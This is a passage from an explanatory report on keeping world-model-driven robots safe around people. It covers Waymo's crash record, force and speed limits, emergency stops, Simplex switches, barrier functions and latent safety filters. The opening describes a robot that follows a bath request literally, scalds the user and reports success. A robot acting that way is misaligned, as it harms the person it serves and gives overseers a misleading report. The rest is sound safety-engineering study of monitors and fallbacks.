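A badly specified goal can do harm in a similar way, and a more capable robot may make it worse. Rachman and colleagues caption one illustration with a request to a robot: "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." The request doesn't mention that the water must not scald, so a robot could efficiently heat it to a dangerous temperature and report success, having followed the request literally. V-JEPA 2's planner had a similar gap because its score didn't account for people in the way.

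Better prediction doesn't fix such a goal. A planner with a perfect world model would find the fastest route to the goal image even more reliably, even if that route went through someone's hand. Perlo and colleagues give a more extreme, hypothetical example, in which a swarm of robots stuck in a physical jam run people over while trying to free themselves. The mechanism is easy to work out on paper. This kind of failure is hard to reverse because nothing in the goal marks the outcome as an error, so the robot keeps going and the harm can continue until a person notices.

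### Waymo's record on public roads

Waymo's driverless cars provide by far the most evidence about autonomous robots among people. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, the cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, 95% fewer that caused serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

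These figures are Waymo's own, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American insurers, examined roughly 50 million of the miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Over 50 million miles, that is about 64 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 203. The reduction varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco.

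On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

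The ban is consistent with the crash record. Few miles of driving include a construction closure, so a car that handles closures badly can still have a very low average crash rate. Road workers are also in danger as soon as the car enters the closure, so regulators had reason to act before anyone was hurt.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. He also stressed that remote staff can help a car in trouble. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that a closely managed fleet of autonomous machines can be safer than people at one task, but much weaker evidence about the safety of a general-purpose robot whose world model sends commands directly to its hands.

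### One fault in every machine

The three cars at Burlingame illustrate a risk that human drivers mostly don't pose, which is that cars running the same software can all misread a road closure in the same way. Sataua's report doesn't identify the cause, so a shared software fault is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and to corrective changes. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but according to the regulator its cars kept entering construction zones.

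A software update could spread a new fault even faster. Suppose a company runs 10,000 robots, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, the company sees about one a day and can learn from each. If they all come from a single shared fault, the daily average is the same, but all 10,000 robots fail on the same day, about once every 27 years on average. A real fleet would fall somewhere in between, because a fault usually needs a trigger, such as a particular kind of floor or an unfamiliar uniform, and the robots would not all encounter it at once.

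The company can send out the old model again, but that doesn't help anyone already hurt. Gao and colleagues write that newly trained weights (the numbers that determine a network's behavior) need validation before release, and that releasing them doesn't by itself put them in control of a robot. An operator can therefore try the new model on a few machines first. None of the injuries described above was traced to an update that had reached a whole fleet, so for robots this failure is still mainly hypothetical. Waymo's repeated closures are a partial precedent, though they caused no harm.

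### Growing danger or unreliable machines

Researchers disagree about how bad such accidents could become. Perlo and colleagues expect potential harm to become more severe as robots become more capable and more common. They also expect software to improve with fewer people slowing it down, which would leave less time to respond to problems. They cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Both robot errors and a faster pace of work could cause such increases, so the reports don't establish how much the control software contributes.

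Sceptics note that a robot can hurt only people within its reach, and that today's versatile robots still struggle with ordinary tasks. Rachman and colleagues call them "glitchy", say that a strong wind can upset an advanced humanoid, and regard forecasts of billions of robots as wildly speculative. They see reliability as the core need. They point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day, and that in a hospital one of those mistakes could kill someone.

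The two views are easier to compare if we write down the expected number of injuries per day:

$$\text{injuries} = N \times m \times p \times q$$

Here $N$ is the number of robots at work, $m$ the number of movements each makes in a day, $p$ the chance that a movement is a mistake and $q$ the chance that a mistake injures someone. In the 99% example, $m \times p$ is 100. Nobody has measured $q$ for general-purpose robots, but suppose it is 1 in 100,000. One robot would then injure someone about every three years, which its owner might put down to bad luck. A fleet of 82,000 robots would cause 82 injuries a day.

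That number of robots is plausible. Rachman and colleagues report that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and that forecasters expect around 82,000 in 2026, about 33 times as many. If the number of robots at work grew by the same factor, mistakes would have to become 33 times rarer, or less harmful, to keep injuries level. Stronger robots working closer to people would instead raise $q$. So reliability may be the main problem for each robot while the total harm still grows.

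Eighty-two separate injuries a day would be a serious public health problem rather than a single disaster, and regulators would see it coming and could respond, as California did. But the formula gives only an average, so it would give the same result for the company whose 10,000 robots all fail on one day. The harm that day would depend largely on how quickly someone could halt the fleet. Waymo has paused its freeway rides twice in one year, with no injuries in the latest incidents, but it could move its cars to slower streets. Halting a robot that is holding a patient halfway between a bed and a chair is harder because the robot has no easy place to stop.

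## Which safeguards work without trusting the world model?

Some safeguards limit what a robot can do even if its world model gets every prediction wrong. They act through the robot's body, its motors, separate sensors, or a simple program that calculates braking distances from measured positions. Most are older than learned world models, and engineers understand them well. They mainly protect people from being struck or crushed, but a household robot can do harm in other ways.

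### Limiting the force of a collision

A light, soft robot does less damage when it hits someone. Designers can pad an arm or build springs into its joints so that it gives way when it meets resistance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies, most of which concentrate on physical safety of this kind, including parts that yield on contact and control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls.

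The electronics that drive each motor can also cap its torque (turning force), regardless of the model's commands. If a joint is limited to 50 newton-metres, a hand 50 cm away can press with at most 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg load. But if the arm folds so the hand is 25 cm from the joint, the same cap allows 200 newtons. The torque limit therefore has to suit the arm's most dangerous position.

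A fast-moving hand can hit harder than its motors can press, so speed needs a limit of its own. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work near people, contains a rule called power and force limiting. The rule permits contact, but as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, the energy transferred to the person must stay below a threshold, which translates into a maximum speed. If we treat the body part as a spring, the limit is

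$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the highest permitted contact force, $k$ the stiffness of the body part, $m_r$ the moving mass of the robot and $m_h$ the mass of the body part.

As an illustration, suppose the permitted force is 100 newtons and the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre. An arm with a moving mass of 4 kg could then approach a 1 kg body part, such as a forearm, at 0.5 m/s, but a 40 kg trunk at only 0.23 m/s. With a moving mass of 40 kg, those limits would fall to 0.45 and 0.10 m/s. A lighter arm helps most when the body part can't easily move out of the way. Actual force and pressure limits differ by body region, and *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) points to the specification's annex, which tabulates them.

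The calculation also assumes a blunt surface. It would not make a knife safe, or a mug of hot coffee.

### Stopping before a person can reach the robot

The other main rule in ISO/TS 15066, speed and separation monitoring, requires a moving robot to slow down or stop early enough to be at rest before a person can reach it. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated much of this material.

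Factories usually apply the rule with a light curtain, a row of light beams around the robot's workspace. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the robot stops as soon as someone crosses it. Laser scanners or cameras that measure the person's distance continuously allow the robot to slow down by degrees instead. Either way, the minimum distance is

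$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ the robot's speed towards the person. The robot takes time $T_r$ to react and $T_s$ to brake, and travels a distance $S_s$ while braking. $C$ is an allowance for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor responds. If nothing measures the person's speed, the rule sets $v_h$ to 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk (*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, 2021).

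Take an arm whose hand moves towards someone at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s². Braking takes 0.4 seconds and 20 cm. During the half second between detection and standstill, the person could walk 80 cm. The hand covers another 10 cm before the brakes act. If we allow 10 cm for $C$, the minimum distance is

$$0.80 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.20 \text{ m}$$

A robot hand moving at 1 m/s must stay at least 1.2 m from a person, and two thirds of that distance allows for the person's own movement. The same calculation gives a speed limit for every distance. At 68 cm the hand may move at up to 0.5 m/s, and at 26 cm it must be stationary.

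Reaction time is a good reason to keep the stop signal out of the world model. If the signal had to pass through a world-action model with DreamZero's timing, the reaction time would be about 0.29 seconds and the minimum distance would grow by half a metre, to nearly 1.7 m, even if the model always made the right decision.

Published safety distances vary a lot. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 80 cm for a small arm, the UR3, moving at 0.5 m/s with a stopping time of 0.4 seconds. For the larger UR10e moving at 5 m/s, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives only 23.6 cm, before allowing for errors in the sensor that detects people and the reach of a hand. That figure uses a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 cm, but a robot braking steadily from 5 m/s would travel 25 cm in that time, which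 would raise the total to about 44 cm. Whoever sets up the robot needs a stopping time and a stopping distance measured in the same movement.

More detailed measurements of a person can let a robot work closer to them. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes methods that calculate every place the robot and the person could occupy by the time the robot stops. With continuous measurements of the person's pose, the robot can keep working when they are only about 20 cm away.

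It is harder to calculate how far away a light curtain must be when the robot has legs, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) found. The robot can walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side, so their speeds add up. Its stopping time also depends on its balance and on where it is in its stride. If stopping takes one second and the robot is walking at 0.5 m/s, the distance before adding $C$ rises from 1.6 to 2.1 m. The paper uses the longest measured stopping time and describes the result as a worst-case bound, not a certified distance.

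Keeping a distance also rules out some jobs people want robots to do. A robot can't hand a mug to a seated resident from 1.2 m away. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, similarly objected in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) that warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact, whereas humanoids are valuable because they touch things. For the last stretch of a handover, the robot would have to rely on force limits.

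### The emergency stop

An emergency stop has to work even when the control software fails. On a robot arm bolted to the floor, pressing the button interrupts a safety circuit that removes power from the motors and applies the brakes. The signal doesn't pass through the computer running the world model, so a frozen or badly mistaken model can't block it.

Removing power makes a balancing robot fall. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a version of this problem with Digit, the company's two-legged warehouse robot. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost contact with that controller. They next put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot and gave Digit a "category 1" stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains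 that this kind of stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling over.

A controlled stop is less independent than cutting the power, because some software must keep the robot upright until the stop is complete. If the balancing software has itself failed, as reportedly happened when Unitree's H1 thrashed during a test, people may have to cut the power and let the robot fall.

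The emergency stop also depends on someone pressing the button in time, and some robots don't have one. Wise said at a 2025 trade show that humanoid makers were "silent with regards to safety" and that their robots lacked even a basic red button.

### An untrusted controller with a trusted one behind it

Nobody can prove that a neural network with 14 billion parameters will always choose a safe movement. The Simplex architecture therefore adds a second controller that is simple enough to verify. The untrusted network does the task, the verified controller keeps the robot safe, and a switch selects which one commands the motors. Aerospace engineers call Simplex and related methods runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs et al., 2021) gives an introduction to these methods.

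For the arm in the example above, the untrusted controller could be a world-action model, and the trusted one a routine that brakes in a straight line. Before passing on a command, the switch calculates where the arm would be after carrying it out, and whether the brakes could still stop the arm short of the nearest obstacle. If they could, the switch passes the command on; otherwise, the braking routine takes over. The engineers have to verify the switch, the braking routine and the sensors they rely on, but not the world-action model.

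The switch has to act while the trusted controller can still succeed. At 1 m/s the arm needs 20 cm to stop, so switching 15 cm from the obstacle would be too late. The hand could travel 1.6 m during a DreamZero chunk, so the switch has to check each of the 48 commands, or the whole path, rather than only the starting position.

Hsu, Hu and Fisac showed in their 2024 review, *The Safety Filter*, that many such methods share a structure. Each has a fallback that can keep the robot safe, a monitor that checks whether the fallback still can, and a rule for intervening. *Safety with Agency* (2025) credits the review with providing a single framework for analysing methods that look different mathematically. Simplex intervenes by switching controllers. Speed and separation monitoring also fits this structure, with $S_p$ as the monitor's threshold and a stop as the fallback.

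A better fallback gives the task policy more freedom. If a cart is rolling towards the robot, a fallback that can only brake may be useless, but one that can also step aside may still avoid a collision, so the filter can wait longer before it intervenes. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters by the states in which each leaves the task policy alone.

### Control barrier functions

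A switch that waits until the last moment has to brake hard, which is a poor way to treat a full mug of coffee. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$, which an engineer chooses so that it is negative in every state the robot must avoid and zero or positive in the states it may occupy. The filter then accepts an action $u$ only if

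$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from danger $h$ is large, so the condition lets it fall quickly. As $h$ shrinks, the permitted rate of fall shrinks with it, and at $h=0$ the function may not fall at all. Starting from a positive value, $h$ can never drop faster than $e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero without crossing it.

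If the task policy proposes an action $u_{\text{task}}$ that breaks the condition, the filter looks for the nearest action that satisfies it:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{task}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The search also stays within the motors' limits. For many robots the condition is linear in $u$, so a computer can solve the problem many times a second.

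Consider a hand moving straight towards a fixed obstacle at speed $v$, with a distance $d$ left to go and brakes that can slow it by at most $b$. It can stop in time only if $d$ is at least the braking distance $v^2/2b$, so a natural choice is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The distance shrinks at the rate $v$, and the speed changes at the rate $u$, the commanded acceleration. Hence $\dot h = -v - vu/b$, and the condition becomes

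$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $v = 1$ m/s, $b = 2.5$ m/s² and $\alpha = 2$ per second, this gives:

| Distance left | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 m | 1.00 m | +2.5 m/s² |
| 0.70 m | 0.50 m | 0 |
| 0.60 m | 0.40 m | −0.5 m/s² |
| 0.30 m | 0.10 m | −2.0 m/s² |
| 0.20 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² |

Suppose the task policy keeps commanding the hand to move at 1 m/s. The barrier-function filter doesn't change the command until the obstacle is 70 cm away, then begins to brake gently. A Simplex switch with the same brakes could wait until about 20 cm and then apply them fully. With the filter, the hand has already slowed down by that distance. The drawback is that the filter interferes sooner, and a smaller $\alpha$ would make it interfere sooner still.

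### What the methods need to know

The guarantee depends on accurate measurements and a correct description of the robot's motion. If the sensor places the obstacle 5 cm too far away, the filter brakes 5 cm too late. If a heavy load reduces the hand's maximum deceleration from 2.5 to 2.0 m/s², the hand needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s, so a filter that brakes fully at 20 cm will let it hit the obstacle. Engineers can add a margin for both errors, as $C$ does in the separation rule, but a wider margin causes more false refusals. People also move, unlike the obstacle in the example. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) simplifies the separation formula by assuming that people move more slowly than the robot, an assumption that could fail if someone stumbles or lunges.

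Somebody also has to write down $h$, which was easy for one hand and one obstacle but is much harder for an arm with seven joints among moving people. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) covers barrier functions alongside Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which can compute a suitable function and the matching fallback from the set of states that count as failures, called the failure set. But *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) explains that the traditional method assumes the robot's exact state is available and engineers have a model of how it changes.

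A rule against hitting the wall can be stated in terms of distances, but a rule against spilling coffee is much harder to express. Spilling depends on how full the mug is, how the coffee sloshes and whether the fingers are slipping, and the joint sensors measure none of these. An engineer could instead limit how far the gripper tilts and how sharply it accelerates, but this would needlessly slow down a robot carrying an empty mug and would not detect a full mug sliding out of a level gripper.

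In the care-home accident described earlier, the robot's hand touched nobody and no motor exceeded its force limit, so power and force limiting would have allowed the movement. A barrier function based on the distance between the hand and the resident would also have allowed it, unless it kept the hand too far away to deliver the coffee. Accidents like this are the main argument for learning barrier functions in a world model's latent space, even though that means trusting the model again.

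### Agility's Digit 5

Agility unveiled its fifth-generation humanoid on September 15, 2026. Earlier Digits worked behind physical barriers. Agility aims for the new robot to share a space with people "at a safe distance without relying on barriers", which it calls cooperative safety. Wise distinguished this from collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot may handle the same object at once. Cooperative safety is therefore close to speed and separation monitoring, with the sensors on the robot.

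According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Digit 5 detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also uses lights and sounds to warn people that it is about to move. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that an independent onboard safety controller can intervene without a cloud connection. Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026) describes a pendant, developed with FORT Robotics, that lets a supervisor halt a robot at once.

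Digit 5 is too heavy and strong for low weight or limited force to serve as a safeguard. It weighs 129 kg, and lifting its rated load of 22.7 kg takes an upward force of more than 220 newtons. If its centre of mass is 90 cm above the floor, a fall would release about 1,100 joules, five times as much as a fall by the much smaller G1. Sitting down is a sensible response, because a seated robot would fall a shorter distance.

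Digit's safety system doesn't depend on whatever generates the robot's movements, but it does depend on another learned model that detects people. If that model misses a worker kneeling behind a pallet, the controller has no distance to monitor and nothing to trigger a stop. Agility plans to run the detector on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer, which NVIDIA says has a safety processor physically isolated from the main one, with its own power and clock. This isolation protects the stop signal if the main processor crashes, but it doesn't help if the detector misses a person. Agility lists detecting AI failures and monitoring deployed models among its safety principles.

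NVIDIA also offers a system that watches a workplace through cameras on the building, and it shows how layers of protection can depend on each other. In NVIDIA's example, the system temporarily switches off an autonomous forklift's onboard safety functions inside a trailer when the cameras see nobody in the loading area. This keeps the forklift from stopping for cargo and trailer walls, but protection depends on the cameras while those functions are off. Software checks the camera images for problems such as dimmed lights and restores the onboard safety functions if it finds any.

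There is still little evidence on Digit 5 itself. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but by earlier robots kept apart from workers, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the new one avoids people. Agility's description of its safety design doesn't include the rate at which the detector misses people or the robot's stopping distance. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's interviewee said that the company had solved cooperative safety, but MoveTheNeedle.news still described it as a development objective in November 2026. The first customers are due to get access in the first half of 2027. According to NVIDIA, final certification by an outside body comes after an inspection by NVIDIA's own laboratory.

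## How does a safety filter inside a world model decide when to override?

A safety filter inside a world model overrides the task policy when the model predicts that the proposed action would lead to a state from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced this method, which they call a latent safety filter, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They designed it for failures that a camera can see, like the spilled coffee. In their main test, a robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles candies without spilling any.

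### Recognising a failure

People first label the recorded camera images that show a failure, such as sweets lying on the table. A small network then learns to output a number $\ell(z)$, called the failure margin, that is positive when the latent $z$ comes from a safe image and negative when it comes from one that shows a failure. The failure set consists of all latents with a negative failure margin.

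When the only danger is a collision, engineers normally use the distance to the obstacle as the margin. A spill has no comparable distance, so the filter uses the classifier's output instead. The labels are easy to collect because a person can see whether sweets have spilled, but would struggle to estimate how close the bag is to spilling.

The margin describes only the present, though, so a robot that waited for it to turn negative would not stop until the sweets were already on the table.

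### States with no way out

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding the states that lead to failure whatever the robot does. It gives each state a safety value $V$, which is the lowest margin the robot will encounter from that state onward if it always takes the safest available action:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\Big\}, \qquad z' = f(z,a)$$

Here $f$ is the world model's dynamics network, and $z'$ is the latent state it predicts after action $a$. The maximum selects the safest action. The minimum keeps the worst margin along the way, so picking up the sweets afterward doesn't cancel the spill. If $V(z)$ is negative, even the best sequence of actions leads to failure. If the world model predicts a distribution over next states instead of a single one, the equation uses the average of $V$ over that distribution.

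Suppose the arm has gripped an open bag by its closed end, and the bag is lying on the table. The arm can slide the bag sideways or jerk it upward. With invented margins, the calculation looks like this:

| State | Margin $\ell$ | Best $V$ among next states | Safety value $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag at rest on the table | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bag sliding along the table | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bag jerked upward, sweets moving inside | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
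| Sweets at the opening | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| A few sweets on the table | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The calculation is easiest to follow backward from the failure. Once a few sweets are on the table, $V$ is −0.4. With the sweets at the opening, the arm can stop and spill a few, or keep lifting and spill most of the bag, for a value of, say, −0.8. Stopping is better and gives $\min\{0.2, -0.4\} = -0.4$. One step earlier, nothing has fallen and the margin is 0.6, but every action leads to the sweets reaching the opening, so $V$ is again −0.4 and slowing down or tilting the bag would no longer prevent a spill.

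While the bag is at rest, the arm still has a safe option. Sliding leads to a state with a value of 0.7, so the resting state has a value of $\min\{0.8, 0.7\} = 0.7$. The filter therefore has to block the jerk before it starts.

### Learning the value in imagination

Traditional reachability software divides the possible states into a grid and calculates $V$ for each cell. With 100 cells per dimension, a car described by its position and heading needs a million cells, and each additional dimension multiplies that by 100. The latent in the Skittles test had 98,304 numbers, so using a grid was infeasible.

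Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy instead trained one network to estimate $V$ and another, the fallback policy, to choose the action with the highest $V$. Both learned by trial and error inside the world model, much as a Dreamer policy does, so training required no more spilled sweets and no demonstrations of recovery. In one of the simulated tests, each imagined rollout started from a recorded observation and lasted 25 steps, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the training data.

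Learning requires a small change to the equation, because the original has more than one solution. Setting $V$ to −100 everywhere satisfies it, for example, since the minimum of any margin and −100 is −100. A network could settle on that answer and treat every state as hopeless. The discounted form removes the problem:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\Big\}$$

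The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Repeatedly applying this discounted version converges to a single solution, which approaches the original safety value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Discounting gives less weight to failures that are further away, so a filter trained with a low $\gamma$ can accept an action that makes failure certain. In a longer version of the bag example, the margin stays at 0.6 until the sweets reach the opening. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $V$ is about −0.25 two steps before the spill and only −0.02 five steps before it. At six steps it is +0.04, even though the spill is just as unavoidable. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $V$ stays negative until more than 50 steps before the spill.

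### The switching rule

At run time, the filter takes the action $a_{\text{task}}$ that the task policy proposes, uses the world model to predict the next latent $\hat z_{t+1}$, and looks up its value:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(\hat z_{t+1}) > \delta \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the fallback policy and $\delta$ the threshold. In theory a threshold of zero would do. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm, to allow for numerical errors and delays. In the bag example, with a threshold of 0.3, the filter would let the arm slide the bag (0.7) but replace the jerk (−0.4) with the fallback's action.

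This is the same arrangement as Simplex, with a learned monitor and a learned fallback in place of verified ones. The filter predicts only one step ahead because $V$ already summarises what can happen afterward, so prediction errors have little time to grow while the robot is running. But errors in the imagined rollouts used for training can end up in $V$.

The filter also doesn't need information about what proposes the actions, so the same filter can check actions from a planner, a world-action model or a person with a remote control.

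### A car with a known answer

A learned $V$ is hard to check when the true one is unknown. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy therefore began with a simulated car for which a grid calculation gives a nearly exact $V$. The car moves at a constant 1 m/s, can't brake, and has a minimum turning radius of 80 cm. It has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 50 cm. If it is heading straight for the middle of the obstacle, it has to start turning at least 52 cm from the edge, so the states from which a collision is unavoidable extend well beyond the obstacle.

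The latent filter's only inputs were the car's heading and an image of the scene. The researchers trained its world model on 2,000 recordings of random driving. For comparison, they trained a second filter in the same way but gave it the car's exact position and the true laws of motion.

The latent filter mistook about 1.4% of unsafe states for safe ones, compared with 5% for the filter that had the exact information. It was also more cautious, rejecting 2.7% of safe states compared with 1%. Each filter's fallback policy then drove from 250 starting points where a perfect driver could avoid the obstacle. The latent filter's policy succeeded from 240 of them and the other filter's from 246. Working from images therefore reduced performance very little, at least in a world with one obstacle, three steering commands and plenty of training data.

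### An open bag of Skittles

The physical test used a Franka Research 3, a common laboratory arm, with one camera on its wrist and another beside the table. Its world model was DINO-WM, the type that Khan and Šiljak later tested on a slippery floor. The training data were 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 in which a person picked up the bag safely, and 150 in which the person spilled sweets. The deliberate spills matter because the filter can prevent only failures that the world model can predict.

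A person first controlled the arm remotely. Without the filter, they could grip the bag by its closed end, pull up sharply and spill the sweets. With the filter on, the fallback took over as the arm began to lift, and the sweets stayed in the bag. When the person moved the bag from side to side by its closed end, the filter slowed the motion without preventing it. It didn't intervene when they lifted the bag by its open end. A limit on speed or height could not have separated these cases, because whether a lift was safe depended on which end the gripper held.

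The researchers then used the same filter with two policies that had learned by imitating people. To make one of them dangerous, they sealed the bag from the inside and recorded 100 demonstrations of someone lifting it by the closed end, so this grip never caused a spill in the training data. Without the filter, the policy spilled sweets from an open bag in 11 of 15 trials, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, losing a single Skittle in three of those trials and 24% of the contents in the fourth.

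A careful policy, trained on 100 good demonstrations, dropped one Skittle in 15 trials both with and without the filter. This suggests that the filter didn't interfere with a policy that was already safe.

Many of the small spills probably happen because the robot can't see where the Skittles are inside the bag. According to the project page for *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, this is why the filter occasionally lets one or two fall. The filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer.

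None of this proves that the robot is safe. Even an exact $V$ would account for failures only as the world model and the classifier represent them, and here the networks only approximate $V$. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, still describes such filters as indispensable in practice for tasks that are hard to model. It also describes an alternative that tests some planned movements in a detailed physics simulator, which can help when an object's weight or friction is unknown.

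Researchers have begun to use latent filters on legged robots too. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies one to Unitree's G1 humanoid, with a boundary of 1 m around each obstacle. The filter runs on a graphics processor outside the robot and sends commands to the controller that moves the legs. It therefore depends on its connection to that controller, as Digit's external safety controller depended on its own connection to the robot.

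### Safety as a cost in the planner

Engineers can make safety part of the score the robot uses to choose its actions, instead of adding a separate filter. Yann LeCun, executive chairman of the startup AMI Labs, has long argued for this. In lecture slides, LeCun (2023) gives the planner a task objective, which measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and fixed "guardrail" objectives, which are meant to ensure safety. The planner searches for actions that minimise all of them. V-JEPA 2's planner had only the task objective.

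If the planner adds the task cost and the guardrail cost, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a guardrail. The newer slides of LeCun (2026) describe actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails", which sounds more like a limit that no gain can outweigh. In either case, a planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can miss harm that comes later. For example, if a plan ends with the bag in the air and the sweets still moving inside, it contains no spill, so a cost for spilled sweets would be zero. The safety value avoids this because it accounts for what can still happen after the action.

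In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested costs of this kind in a Dreamer world model. The model predicts a cost, such as 1 for a collision, alongside the reward, and a critic network estimates the costs beyond the end of a rollout. One version plans while the robot is running by simulating many action sequences and identifying those whose predicted cost is within the limit. If enough sequences qualify, it selects those with the highest predicted reward; otherwise, it ignores the reward and selects for the lowest predicted cost.

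Another version trains a policy in advance, by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J^R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi) - b\big)$$

where $J^R$ is the total predicted reward, $J^C$ the total predicted cost and $b$ the limit on cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the price of a unit of cost, and it rises during training as long as the cost is above the limit. Suppose a fast lift earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 2, a slow lift earns 8 at no cost, and the limit is zero. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the fast lift scores 9 and wins. At $\lambda = 1.5$ it scores only 7, and the policy learns to lift slowly.

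On five simulated navigation tasks with camera images, this trained policy earned about as much reward as an earlier method, LAMBDA, and reduced penalties for unsafe behavior by 94.3%. The planning version did better among moving obstacles, perhaps because it could predict their movement while navigating. The trained policy did better on a task that required wedging itself into a gap in a box and pushing.

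A policy like this learns to do its task safely, whereas a filter only interrupts unsafe behaviour. But Huang and colleagues train on each task separately, so the policy must learn safety again for each new task. The trained version also has no safety check at run time. The planning version does compare predicted costs before acting, but it may favour sequences whose cost the model underestimates, just as other planners may favour sequences that their models mispredict.

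### What the comparison found

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy compared their filter with two cost-based methods, but not with SafeDreamer itself. In their simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but not to knock them over. A rule against contact would have made the task impossible.

The task policy was a Dreamer policy that already received a penalty for every toppled block. The researchers ran it alone, then with the latent filter, and then with a filter based on an earlier method called SQRL. SQRL's filter uses the same world model and failure classifier but estimates the risk of a future failure, and it refuses actions whose risk is above a chosen limit. Each version made 50 attempts:

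| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
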